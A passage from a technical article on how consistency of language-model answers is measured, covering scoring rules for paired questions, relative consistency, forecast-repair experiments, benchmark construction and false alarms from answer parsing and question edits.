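| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the constraints | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Full method without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
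| Full method without the written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten forecasts of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Projection and the instructed GPT-5.1 both produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee better forecasts, and the two methods would get the same consistency score. Less consistent forecasts can also be just as accurate. The version trained without a penalty for contradictions left far more of them than the full method, but the 0.4-point difference in accuracy between the two is well within chance.

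The accuracy seems to have come mainly from the written reasons. Without them, the trained model improved the Brier score by about as much as projection, which also uses only the numbers. Related questions mattered much less, since ten separate attempts at the same question worked almost as well. The full method's advantage over a plain average of ten forecasts was statistically significant for consistency but not for accuracy.

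The results also suggest why Paleka's negation repair made forecasts worse. A consistent forecaster has the same Brier score on a question and its complement, because an error of 0.2 on one is an error of 0.2 on the other. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on the complements, so it forecast the same events less accurately when asked about the opposite outcome. If GPT-4o-mini had the same weakness, combining its two answers would have mixed a better forecast with a worse one.

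GPT-5.1 also revised the groups of forecasts under two prompts. The first prompt included the probabilities and the constraints but not the reasons, and the revised forecasts were perfectly consistent but 4.0% less accurate. The second included the reasons but no explicit list of constraints. With that prompt, the forecasts improved by 5.8%, but contradictions between nested events fell by only 2%.

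## What consistency scores add to accuracy

A consistency score depends on how correct answers are distributed across related questions, which accuracy ignores. Researchers calculate consistency in several ways, and the choice of method can affect which of two models looks better.

### Four scoring rules for the same answers

Suppose we show two models the same 20 photographs of dogs. For each photograph, they answer "Is there a dog in the picture?" and then a follow-up question. The correct answer is always "yes".

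| First answer, follow-up answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 12 | 10 |
| yes, no | 4 | 1 |
| no, yes | 0 | 7 |
| no, no | 4 | 2 |

Both models answer 28 of the 40 questions correctly, so their accuracy is 70%.

Which answers contradict each other depends on the follow-up question. Suppose the first question is "Is there a dog in the picture?" If the follow-up is "Does the picture show a dog?", the two answers must match. If the follow-up is "Is there an animal in the picture?", only "yes" followed by "no" is a contradiction. A "no" followed by a "yes" is consistent, because the picture could show a cat.

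| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Follow-up correct, given a correct first answer | 12/16 = 75% | 10/11 = 91% |
| No contradiction, when the follow-up means the same | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| No broken implication, when "yes" to the first only implies "yes" to the follow-up | 16/20 = 80% | 19/20 = 95% |

Model A wins under two of the rules and Model B under the other two.

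Contrast sets require every answer to be correct, and Geva and colleagues used the same rule. Ribeiro and colleagues scored follow-up questions only when the first answer was correct, as did *GQA* (2019), a dataset of questions about photographs. For each set of paired questions, *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) reported how often both answers were correct and, separately, how often they were consistent, whether or not they were correct.

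The implication rule comes from *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023), which treats a question and its answer as a statement. For example, "the horse is white" implies "the horse is not brown", so a model breaks the rule if it affirms the first statement and denies the second. If the model denies that the horse is white, it can give either answer about brown without breaking the rule. When two statements mean the same thing, such as "the pizza is vegetarian" and "the pizza has no meat", the rule applies in both directions.

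In their tests, the statements come from the dataset's recorded answers, so affirming a statement means answering its question correctly. The rule therefore counts the same error as the measure used by Ribeiro and colleagues, a correct first answer with a wrong follow-up, but divides by all the implications, including those with a wrong first answer. It counts those as consistent, while Ribeiro and colleagues leave them out.

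### Which pairs count

Dropping pairs with a wrong first answer means that models are scored on different sets of pairs. Model A's 75% covers 16 photographs and Model B's 91% covers 11. If Model B recognises only large dogs in the middle of the picture, its follow-ups are probably easier. A fairer comparison would use only the photographs for which both models got the first question right.

Keeping every pair has the opposite problem, because a model can avoid contradictions by rarely affirming anything. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested whether models that found one sentence to contradict another still did so when the sentences were swapped. BERT violated this symmetry on 18.1% of all pairs, but on 59.6% of the pairs where it reported a contradiction in at least one order. The first figure is lower because BERT reported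 a contradiction in only about 30% of pairs, and the rest could not count as violations. A model that never reported a contradiction would have a violation rate of zero over all pairs, so Li and colleagues recommend looking at both figures.

For questions with several steps, *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (2022) separately reports a model's accuracy on the main question when it answered all the sub-questions correctly and when it got at least one wrong. If the two figures are close, the model's correct answers to the main question probably don't depend on those steps.

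### Consistent answers that are wrong

In the reversed comparisons described earlier, exactly one of the two questions has the answer "yes". Two extreme cases show how much accuracy and consistency can differ on such pairs.

| What the model does | Accuracy | Both correct | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers correctly | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers wrongly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
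| Always answers "no" | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses (on average) | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The model that is always wrong never contradicts itself, so a check that uses no gold answers can't tell it from a perfect model.

On yes/no pairs like these, a contradiction means that exactly one answer is correct, so

accuracy = share of pairs with both correct + ½ × share of contradictory pairs.

Any two of accuracy, the both-correct score and the contradiction rate determine the third, so reporting the third adds no information. The same relationship holds when the two questions are equivalent and the answers must match, but in that case a model that always answers "no" never contradicts itself.

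*Hob-VL* (Wang, Anand and Narang, 2026) uses questions that combine ten statements about a picture with "and", "or" and "not", and pairs each question with a logically equivalent version. With its thinking mode off, GLM-4.6V-FlashX answered "yes" to 98.6% of the questions written in ordinary language. Its answers contradicted each other on just 1.67% of pairs, but its accuracy was only 50.4%.

On the same questions in logical symbols, thinking made the model more accurate and less consistent:

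| GLM-4.6V-FlashX, symbolic questions | Accuracy | Both correct | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 48.6% | 39.1% | 18.9% |
| Thinking on | 63.5% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

These figures imply that the share of pairs with no correct answer fell from 42% to 18%. Some of those pairs became fully correct, but more became half correct, and a half-correct pair is a contradiction. The rise in contradictions was therefore a side effect of getting more answers right. The both-correct score is also flawed here, because "yes" is the correct answer to both questions in half the pairs. A model that always said "yes" would score 50%, higher than GLM with thinking on.

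A model that tends to repeat its answer will score low on consistency when the two answers must differ. Jimenez and colleagues asked models from around 2020 whether a picture contained any apples and whether it contained no apples. The models answered such negation pairs consistently 18–28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must usually have given the same answer to both questions.

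Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily remove errors, as the forecasting repairs described earlier showed. Tascon-Morales and colleagues took LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, and reversed its answer to the second question whenever a program detected a contradiction. Consistency rose from 76.2% to 87.6%, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.8%, because reversing the correct answer in a contradictory pair leaves two wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Training the model with a penalty for broken implications raised consistency only to 78.8%, but accuracy was almost unchanged at 75.2%. A ranking by consistency alone would put the model with reversed answers first, even though it was the least accurate of the three.

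### Relative consistency

A more accurate model will usually answer both questions correctly in more pairs, even if its correct answers fall at random. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, proposed relative consistency to separate consistency from accuracy. It is the probability that an equally accurate model, with its correct answers spread at random, would be no more consistent than the model tested.

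Suppose a test has n pairs of questions, and a model answers a of the 2n questions correctly. Let c be the number of pairs with both answers correct. Its possible values run from

c_min = max(0, a − n) to c_max = a/2, rounded down.

The number of pairs with both answers correct, c, is largest when the correct answers fall in as few pairs as possible. Each of the 2n − a wrong answers can affect only one pair, so at least n − (2n − a) = a − n pairs have both answers correct. With 20 pairs and 28 correct answers, as in the dog example, c must lie between 8 and 14.

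The next step is to count the arrangements. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The a correct answers can fall among the 2n questions in

M(a) = C(2n, a)

ways. The number of these arrangements with exactly c consistent pairs is

m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c).

C(n, c) counts the ways to choose the pairs that are entirely correct. These pairs contain 2c correct answers. The remaining a − 2c correct answers must each be in a different pair, because two in the same pair would make that pair consistent too. C(n − c, a − 2c) counts the ways to choose these half-correct pairs, and the power of 2 counts the ways to choose which question in each is correct.

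Relative consistency adds up the arrangements with c or fewer consistent pairs and divides by the total:

RC(c, a) = [m(c_min, a) + … + m(c, a)] ÷ M(a).

Take two pairs, with questions 1a and 1b in one and 2a and 2b in the other, and two correct answers. There are C(4, 2) = 6 arrangements:

| Correct answers | Consistent pairs | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b; or 2a and 2b | 1 | 2 |
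| 1a and 2a; 1a and 2b; 1b and 2a; or 1b and 2b | 0 | 4 |

The formula gives the same counts, with m(1, 2) = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 and m(0, 2) = 1 × 1 × 4 = 4. A model with one consistent pair has a relative consistency of 6/6, or 100%. A model with none still gets 4/6, or 67%, because the measure includes ties. A high value on a very small test can therefore be weak evidence of consistency.

On the dog photographs, Model A gets 12 pairs entirely correct, for a relative consistency of 99.9%, and Model B gets 10, for 81%. Spreading the correct answers at random would produce about 9.7 such pairs on average, so Model B's count is close to chance.

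### A better model with a lower score

Johnson and Marasović give an example with 100 pairs in which one model is more accurate and more consistent than another but has much lower relative consistency. The average for randomly spread answers follows from a(a − 1) ÷ (2(2n − 1)).

| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 200 | 130 (65%) | 150 (75%) |
| Consistent pairs, of 100 | 45 | 55 |
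| Possible range | 30–65 | 50–75 |
| Average if spread at random | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Relative consistency | 93.0% | 37.1% |

The less accurate model has about three more consistent pairs than expected by chance, and the more accurate one has about one fewer. The more accurate model is still the better choice for anyone who needs correct answers. Relative consistency serves other purposes, such as testing which of two training methods makes a model more likely to get related questions right together.

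Simpler adjustments can rank the models differently. One is the share of pairs with both answers correct, counting only pairs with at least one correct answer. By that measure, the less accurate model scores 45/85, or 53%, and the more accurate one scores 55/95, or 58%, so the more accurate model ranks higher again.

The main weakness of relative consistency is its assumption that all questions are equally hard. Two questions about one passage are often both easy or both hard, so correct answers tend to fall in the same pairs even if the model's answers are independent. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in 50 easy pairs and a 50% chance in 50 hard ones, and each answer is independent of the others. Its accuracy will average 70%. It will get both answers right in about 53 pairs (0.81 × 50 + 0.25 × 50), while the formula predicts about 49. A model with 53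 consistent pairs and 140 correct answers would have a relative consistency of about 98%, entirely because the questions differ in difficulty. If the changed version in each pair were much harder than the original, relative consistency would be too low instead.

The number of pairs matters too. Johnson and Marasović calculated a relative consistency of 97.8% for a reading-comprehension model with an accuracy of 40.1% and a consistency of 17.6%, only 1.5 points above the roughly 16.1% expected by chance. This probability is high because the test had 974 pairs, and with that many, spreading the correct answers at random rarely gives a consistency even 1.5 points from the average. With 100 pairs, a 1.5-point surplus would be unremarkable. In another test they reanalysed, which had 844 pairs, models trained with three different methods had consistency scores from 52.1% to 64.7%, but the relative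 consistency of all three rounded to 100.0%. Reporting the surplus over chance in percentage points would have shown differences that are not visible in the relative consistency scores.

The formula extends to larger groups, but Johnson and Marasović advise against using it for most of them. If a model tends to get two versions of a question right together, the score for the whole group can be high even when the other versions show no such pattern.

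### Five correct answers in a row

Larger groups also make the ordinary all-correct score harder to interpret. In July 2026, Gu and Chen released CRTBench, which has 350 families of logical questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. A model must answer all five correctly for the family to count as consistent. GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the families. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 98.6% of the base questions correctly and was consistent on 96.9% of the families.

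Some of GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 38.6 points follows from the scoring. If every question were as easy as the base questions and errors were independent, the expected family score would be

0.989⁵ ≈ 94.6%.

That accounts for only about 4 points, but the rewordings were harder than the base questions. One kind was the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini managed 72.4% on these and 84.6% on double negations, compared with 98.7% on sentences put into the passive voice. Pooling all the kinds gives an accuracy of about 90.5% over the 1,750 questions, and

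0.905⁵ ≈ 61%,

which is almost exactly the observed score. (The pooled figure is approximate, because the percentages for each rewording seem to measure agreement with the model's own base answer. With only four base answers wrong, the difference is small.)

The rewordings lowered average accuracy by about 8 points, but requiring all five answers in a family to be correct increased the drop to nearly 39. The counts behind these percentages imply that more than three quarters of the inconsistent families contained exactly one wrong answer. Each of these families still contains a contradiction, and the trouble with contrapositives is a real weakness. But the consistency score of 60.3% mostly reflects an error rate of about one in ten, and the same model would have scored higher in families of three. Comparing that score with the 98.9% for single questions exaggerates how often the model contradicts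 itself on any two versions.

In one category, independent errors don't explain the consistency score. CRTBench has 50 families of five questions about words such as "all" and "some". With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got only 52.4% of these questions right. If its errors were independent, about 4% of the families (0.524⁵), or two of the 50, would be entirely correct, but ten were, because the errors were concentrated in particular families. All 119 errors were answers of "Cannot be determined" to questions that had a definite answer. Without reasoning, the model was right on 98% of the questions and consistent on 92% of the families.

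GPT-5.4's family consistency over the whole benchmark was 86.6% both with and without reasoning, because its losses on these questions cancelled its gains on stacked negations. Like accuracy, a single consistency score can hide opposite changes on different kinds of question.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues gave 13 models from 2025 and earlier several paraphrases of each question (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026). On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wordings and 93.6% when each problem was scored by its most common result across wordings. Yet its results varied between wordings on 15% of the problems.

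Some changes of this kind don't affect correctness. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B's results varied on 47% of the questions, but it was right only about 1% of the time, so it must mostly have been switching between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, correctness and stability side by side for one test. The models had to say whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They judged one statement for each of 93 contracts in 12 requests. Some requests showed only that statement, while others showed 16 more or asked for all the answers in a different order.

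| Model | Accuracy | Correct all 12 times | Same answer all 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75.3% | 67 of 93 | 84 of 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 66 of 93 | 77 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0% | 64 of 93 | 72 of 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 70 of 93 | 76 of 93 |

Jev, a system that chooses from a fixed list of answers, was the least accurate and the most stable. It gave the same wrong answer all 12 times on 17 contracts, while Sonnet did so on 6. Sonnet was correct all 12 times on the most contracts, but only three more than Jev.

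A model's answers can also vary when the request stays the same, so the researchers ran a control on 30 other contracts. Sonnet gave the same answer to all 12 identical requests on 29 of them, but to all 12 varied requests on only 23. Its accuracy was slightly higher with the varied requests (85.3% versus 82.5%), so the accuracy figures did not show that its answers had become less stable.

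## Questions for which constraints are hard to produce

Every check described so far depends on finding two questions whose answers limit each other. Some datasets contain far more of these than others. Geva and colleagues applied the same six kinds of change to three datasets and got thousands of constraints from one of them and only a few dozen from another:

| | DROP | HotpotQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
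| Original questions | 9,536 | 7,405 | 1,301 |
| Constraints | 3,323 | 550 | 56 |
| Numeric | 2,398 | 0 | 0 |
| Boolean | 0 | 549 | 52 |
| ≥ | 825 | 0 | 1 |
| ≤ | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Questions with a constraint | 22.5% | 7.4% | 4% |
| Questions with a changed version and an exact answer | 63.5% | 70.2% | 45.1% |

Only ReplaceArith, which changes a sum to a difference or vice versa, produces inequality constraints (≥ or ≤), so the original question must already involve addition or subtraction. Many DROP questions do, while most HotpotQA questions ask for names or compare two things. Even on DROP, the 925 inequalities can cover at most a tenth of the questions. Most constraints belong to questions that already had a changed version with an exact answer. Only 8.9% of DROP's constraints, or about 300, belong to questions without one.

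These figures partly reflect the rules that Geva and colleagues chose. Removing a condition from a counting question also gives an inequality, but their pipeline doesn't use this rule. More rules would cover more questions, but constraints for some would still be hard to produce for other reasons.

### Questions with a single step

Geva and colleagues give "Where was Barack Obama born?" as an example of a question their method can't change. The question decomposes into one step, with no calculation to swap, comparison to reverse or condition to remove.

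Other methods can handle some questions for which these constraints are hard to produce. For a question about Barack Obama's birthplace, the follow-up rules of 2019 would turn the question and its gold answer into "Was Barack Obama born in Honolulu?", which requires a "yes". *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* tests single facts using knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. For example, a model that accepts "A golden retriever is a dog" must reject its negation. The test also covers implication, transitivity and mutual exclusivity.

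Some of these relations are stricter than others. Two yes/no answers can combine in four ways. Negation allows two of them and implication allows three, so a model guessing at random would break a negation constraint half the time and an implication constraint a quarter of the time.

A program also needs facts about the world to build such constraints, because it can't tell from the wording alone which pairs of places exclude each other. Nobody can be born in both Honolulu and Chicago, but someone born in Honolulu was also born in Hawaii. By contrast, a program can swap a sum and a difference without knowing anything about the subject.

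### Names and free text

Questions answered with names are harder to constrain than questions answered with numbers. One number can be too small given another, but "Sweden" is neither more nor less than "Norway", so a check on two names can usually require only that they match or differ. Requiring a difference is a weak check because almost any wrong name will pass.

The 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected from 44 papers show the same pattern. The most common kind requires two outputs to be equivalent, and the next most common requires them to differ. Relations in which one output must be stronger than another appear mainly in sentiment analysis, where the output is a score.

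Lists of names can be partially ordered by inclusion. The list of EU countries that border France can't contain a country missing from the list of all countries that border France. But to check this, the evaluator must first decide which names match. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a test whose answers are lists, uses exact matching only as a first step, because it misses aliases, abbreviations and translations. A language model then judges the unmatched names, with instructions to reject uncertain matches.

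Deciding whether two free-text answers agree requires even more rules. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) gives its judge a list of "critical tolerance rules". Under one of them, two answers agree even if one contains only part of the other, unless the question asks for a specific number of items or for all of them. This rule can make the verdict on a model's consistency depend on which two answers the evaluator compares. Suppose a model is asked which languages somebody speaks and answers "French", then "French and German", then "German". The first and second answers agree under the rule, as do the second and third, but the first and third don't.

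### Ties and vague words

Reversing a comparison gives a valid constraint only if exactly one direction is true. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore set minimum gaps between the values being compared, including ten degrees for large natural features. They also avoided longitudes near 180°, where comparing signed values can give the wrong answer. For example, Samoa lies east of Fiji, but Fiji is at about 178° east and Samoa at about 172° west, so a program that compared signed longitudes would put Samoa far to the west.

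A model can also treat two different values as equal. If it places two towns with different longitudes at 30° west and answers "no" to both "Is A west of B?" and "Is B west of A?", its answers are consistent, but at least one longitude is wrong. The instructions for reading the models' answers in this study included a separate question about whether a "no" came from equal values.

After all the filtering, an estimated 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous, based on six of 300. The annotator marked a question as ambiguous whenever its meaning was in doubt. The filter that got the rate this low also rejected 21% of the clear questions in a new sample, and more than three fifths of the questions it rejected there were clear.

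For some statements, a valid negation check is hard to write even when the facts are precise. If three of five doors are open, many people would call neither "The doors are open" nor "The doors are not open" true. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tests seven small open models on plural statements of this kind. Without special prompting, the models called neither statement true in 61–97% of cases. They rarely answered "neither" to both, however, and four of the seven answered "false" to both more than half the time. A negation check that requires one true and one false answer would count all these replies as contradictions, even though, on a reasonable reading of the English, neither statement is true.

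### Edits that leave no answer

In reading comprehension, the passage determines the correct answer, even if the passage is false. An evaluator can change "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" to "Barack Obama was born in New York" and expect the answer "New York". Open-domain question answering has no fixed passage, so an edited question must have an answer that is true in the real world. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) argues that editing questions by rule can't ensure this.

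One edit in the study changes "Pet Sematary 2" to "Pet Sematary" in a question about a film's location, which changes the answer from Coweta County, Georgia, to Maine. Adding a number to a title often fails, because the new question may have no answer, as with "Who wrote Middlemarch 2?" Adding "next" to a question about who is president can also produce a question that nobody can answer yet.

Crowdworkers found such edits hard to write because they couldn't tell which edited questions had an answer without a long search. The researchers instead had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, write ten candidates for each question. A program then discarded candidates whose only added word was "first", "last", "new", "next", "original" or "not", because these questions usually had no answer. People looked up the answer unless a Google search confirmed the one the model gave. The researchers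 dropped a question if two annotators disagreed about the answer or either thought the edit was bad.

This produced 2,293 questions, and another 1,050 came from an existing dataset of ambiguous questions. A system that searched Wikipedia before answering got 63% of its training questions and 43% of ordinary test questions right, but only 20–25% of the edited ones. About 70% of the passages it retrieved for an edited question were also retrieved for the original question.

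An answer constraint wouldn't have avoided the need to look things up. Even the weakest useful constraint here, that the two answers must differ, requires someone to know that the film and its sequel had different locations. Edits that build on a known answer don't have this problem. For example, if the gold answer is 6 touchdowns, the question of whether there were more than 4 can always be answered.

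### Events linked only by likelihood

Many related questions don't strictly constrain each other. If a party wins the Senate, it is more likely to win the House, but it could win either one without the other, so no pair of probabilities for the two events is contradictory.

Asking for a third probability helps a little. Suppose a model gives the Senate win a probability of 0.4 and the House win 0.5. The laws of probability allow anything from 0 to 0.4 for winning both. If one win makes the other more likely, the probability of both must exceed

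0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

A forecast of 0.1 for both would break this rule, but the rule rests on the evaluator's opinion about politics. A forecaster who expected voters to split control between the parties could defend 0.1 for both without contradiction.

Yuan and colleagues restrict their method to three strict relations and leave such "soft" constraints to future work. The model that revises the forecasts doesn't find the relations itself, so somebody has to supply them. Yuan and colleagues suggest training another model to do this.

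### When the only check left is to ask again

Some questions have no opposite, which makes it hard to produce constraints that rely on reversing the answer. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) used rewards for consistent answers, rather than gold answers, to train two models that read images. For a question such as "Is the chair left of the table?", they could mirror the picture, swap the two objects, or replace "left" with "right". Each change reverses the answer, so the model's answers to the original and changed versions must differ after one or three changes and match after two.

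This worked well on true/false questions about position, depth, size and relative distance. The larger model's average accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.8%, compared with 79.6% when the researchers trained it on gold answers.

They then tried counting objects and estimating distances in metres. "How many chairs are there?" has no counterpart to swapping "left" and "right", and mirroring the room doesn't change the number of chairs. Every remaining change left the correct answer the same, so the check only compared two answers to what was in effect the same question. For answers y and y′, the reward was

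max(0, 1 − |y − y′| ÷ max(y, y′)).

Answers of 2 and 3 metres score 0.67, and identical answers score 1.

A model can get a perfect consistency score without using the picture if it answers "3" to every counting question. But a model that answered "true" to every question about left and right would fail whenever the answers had to differ.

Training on this weaker check still gave scores close to training on gold answers: 68.3% against 68.8% for counting, and 39.1% against 41.4% for distance. But the counting result says little about whether the model learned to count. The correct counts ran from 2 to 5, and the score gave partial credit for near misses. If the four counts were equally common, a model that always answered "3" would score

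(0.5 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.6) ÷ 4 ≈ 71%.

Choosing one of the four numbers at random would score about 62%. The untrained model scored 0.1%, so it probably wasn't giving answers in a usable form. The training also rewarded correct formatting, which could explain much of the improvement.

One better constraint for counts is that the number of chairs plus the number of tables must equal the total number of chairs and tables. A model that always answers "3" fails this check, but the check requires three questions, and Uscidda and colleagues compare only two answers at a time.

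An evaluator who has both kinds of check can report them separately. *Time as Structure* (2026) asks six questions about whether somebody presented a legal claim on time. Three constraints come from arithmetic or definitions. For example, the number of days late must equal the presentation date minus the deadline. A fourth checks that the verdict stays the same when the question is reworded. The study treats it as a control, because a model that fails only this check is sensitive to phrasing and hasn't made an arithmetic mistake.

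### False alarms from reading the answer

Even a valid constraint can fail because a program misreads the reply. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 arithmetic word problems and restated their numbers in equivalent forms that left the correct answer unchanged, such as 8.23 × 10³ for 8,230 and 200 centimetres for 2 metres.

The program that read the answers accepted scientific notation such as "1.494e4", but not "1.494 × 10^4", which the models often used. The prompt asked only for a number and a unit. Atta-Duncan then converted the second form into the first and ran the same program again:

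| Model | Scientific notation, first reading | Scientific notation, after conversion | Changed units, after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 14.5% | 90.2% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 22.6% | 88.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% | 69.9% |

Most of the apparent failures in scientific notation therefore came from the program, and many of the rest were replies that hit the length limit. Inequality checks are vulnerable to the same program error. If a program read only "1.494" from "1.494 × 10^4 litres", the answer would appear to be below almost any reasonable lower bound.

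Mistral made real errors when the units were changed. For example, it calculated that 11 boards of 330 centimetres come to 3,630 centimetres, then answered "3630 meters". Of its 301 remaining errors in this group, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. A more tolerant parser would not fix these, and a Numeric constraint would accept all of them.

Atta-Duncan also tested whether disagreement between number formats could warn of a wrong final answer, taking the majority of three replies as the final answer. Across the five models, disagreement produced 122 warnings, and the final answer was right in 121 of those cases. Changing the wording instead of the numbers produced only 15 warnings. The models made very few errors on these problems, so either method had few to detect. A false alarm here means only that the majority answer was correct despite the warning. The model was still inconsistent,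 because its replies differed.

### False alarms from changing the question

Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests, which cover a much wider range of changes. About 40% of the violations they checked by hand were false alarms.

The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a model that then gives a different answer is hardly at fault. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% arose because the program didn't treat "unknown" and a similar reply as equivalent. When the models had to name the relation between two people, 24% arose because several answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no false alarms of this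 kind, because it allows only three fixed answers.

Running a test again doesn't reliably separate false alarms from real faults. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine more times. Among those they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, as did 46% of the false alarms caused by a badly changed input, because repeating a test doesn't fix a faulty question.

The tests also missed about three quarters of the wrong original answers. In about 27% of all tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, while in about 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed.

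### Can language models write and check the questions?

Language models have made it much easier to write related questions. They can produce a follow-up to a one-step question, suggest edits that no rule covers, and phrase the result naturally. For strict relations, they can also do this with very few faulty groups. Yuan and colleagues found no errors in the 150 groups they checked by hand, though the true error rate could still be up to about 2%.

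Checking is less dependable. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable. This task differs from question answering, but its datasets have the unusual advantage of recording the judgment of every human who checked a pair. On 19 of 348 English pairs, at most half of the human judges preferred the intended sentence.

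Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each chose the better sentence in every pair. They agreed with the human majority on 93.7–95.3% of pairs, more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, compared with 47% for a single human judge. Because faults are rare, high agreement doesn't show that a model can detect them, and a checker that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 95% of the time. The models did better on Quebec French, catching 38–46% of the faulty pairs, compared with 50% for one human judge.

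The pairs that a model wrongly rejected were also unusually hard for other models. In the main test, Gemini rated each sentence separately and rejected a pair unless the intended sentence scored higher. Ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on the sound pairs Gemini rejected than on those it accepted. Removing every pair Gemini rejected raised their average accuracy by 5.6 points but hardly changed their ranking. Removing the same number of random pairs did not change their average accuracy.

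Arcuschin and colleagues accept that filtering discards some clear questions because, in their view, this only reduces coverage. But if the filter rejects questions that language models tend to misread, it also removes some of the contradictions that the test is meant to find. Tang and Qu show that this happens with grammar, but nobody appears to have measured it for paired questions.

People can still check the questions fairly quickly. In the study by Geva and colleagues, crowdworkers took a median of 31 seconds to validate a generated example. At that rate, one person could check all 3,323 DROP constraints in about 29 hours. Checking would remove badly written questions, but names would still have no order, and a likely connection between two events would still be uncertain.
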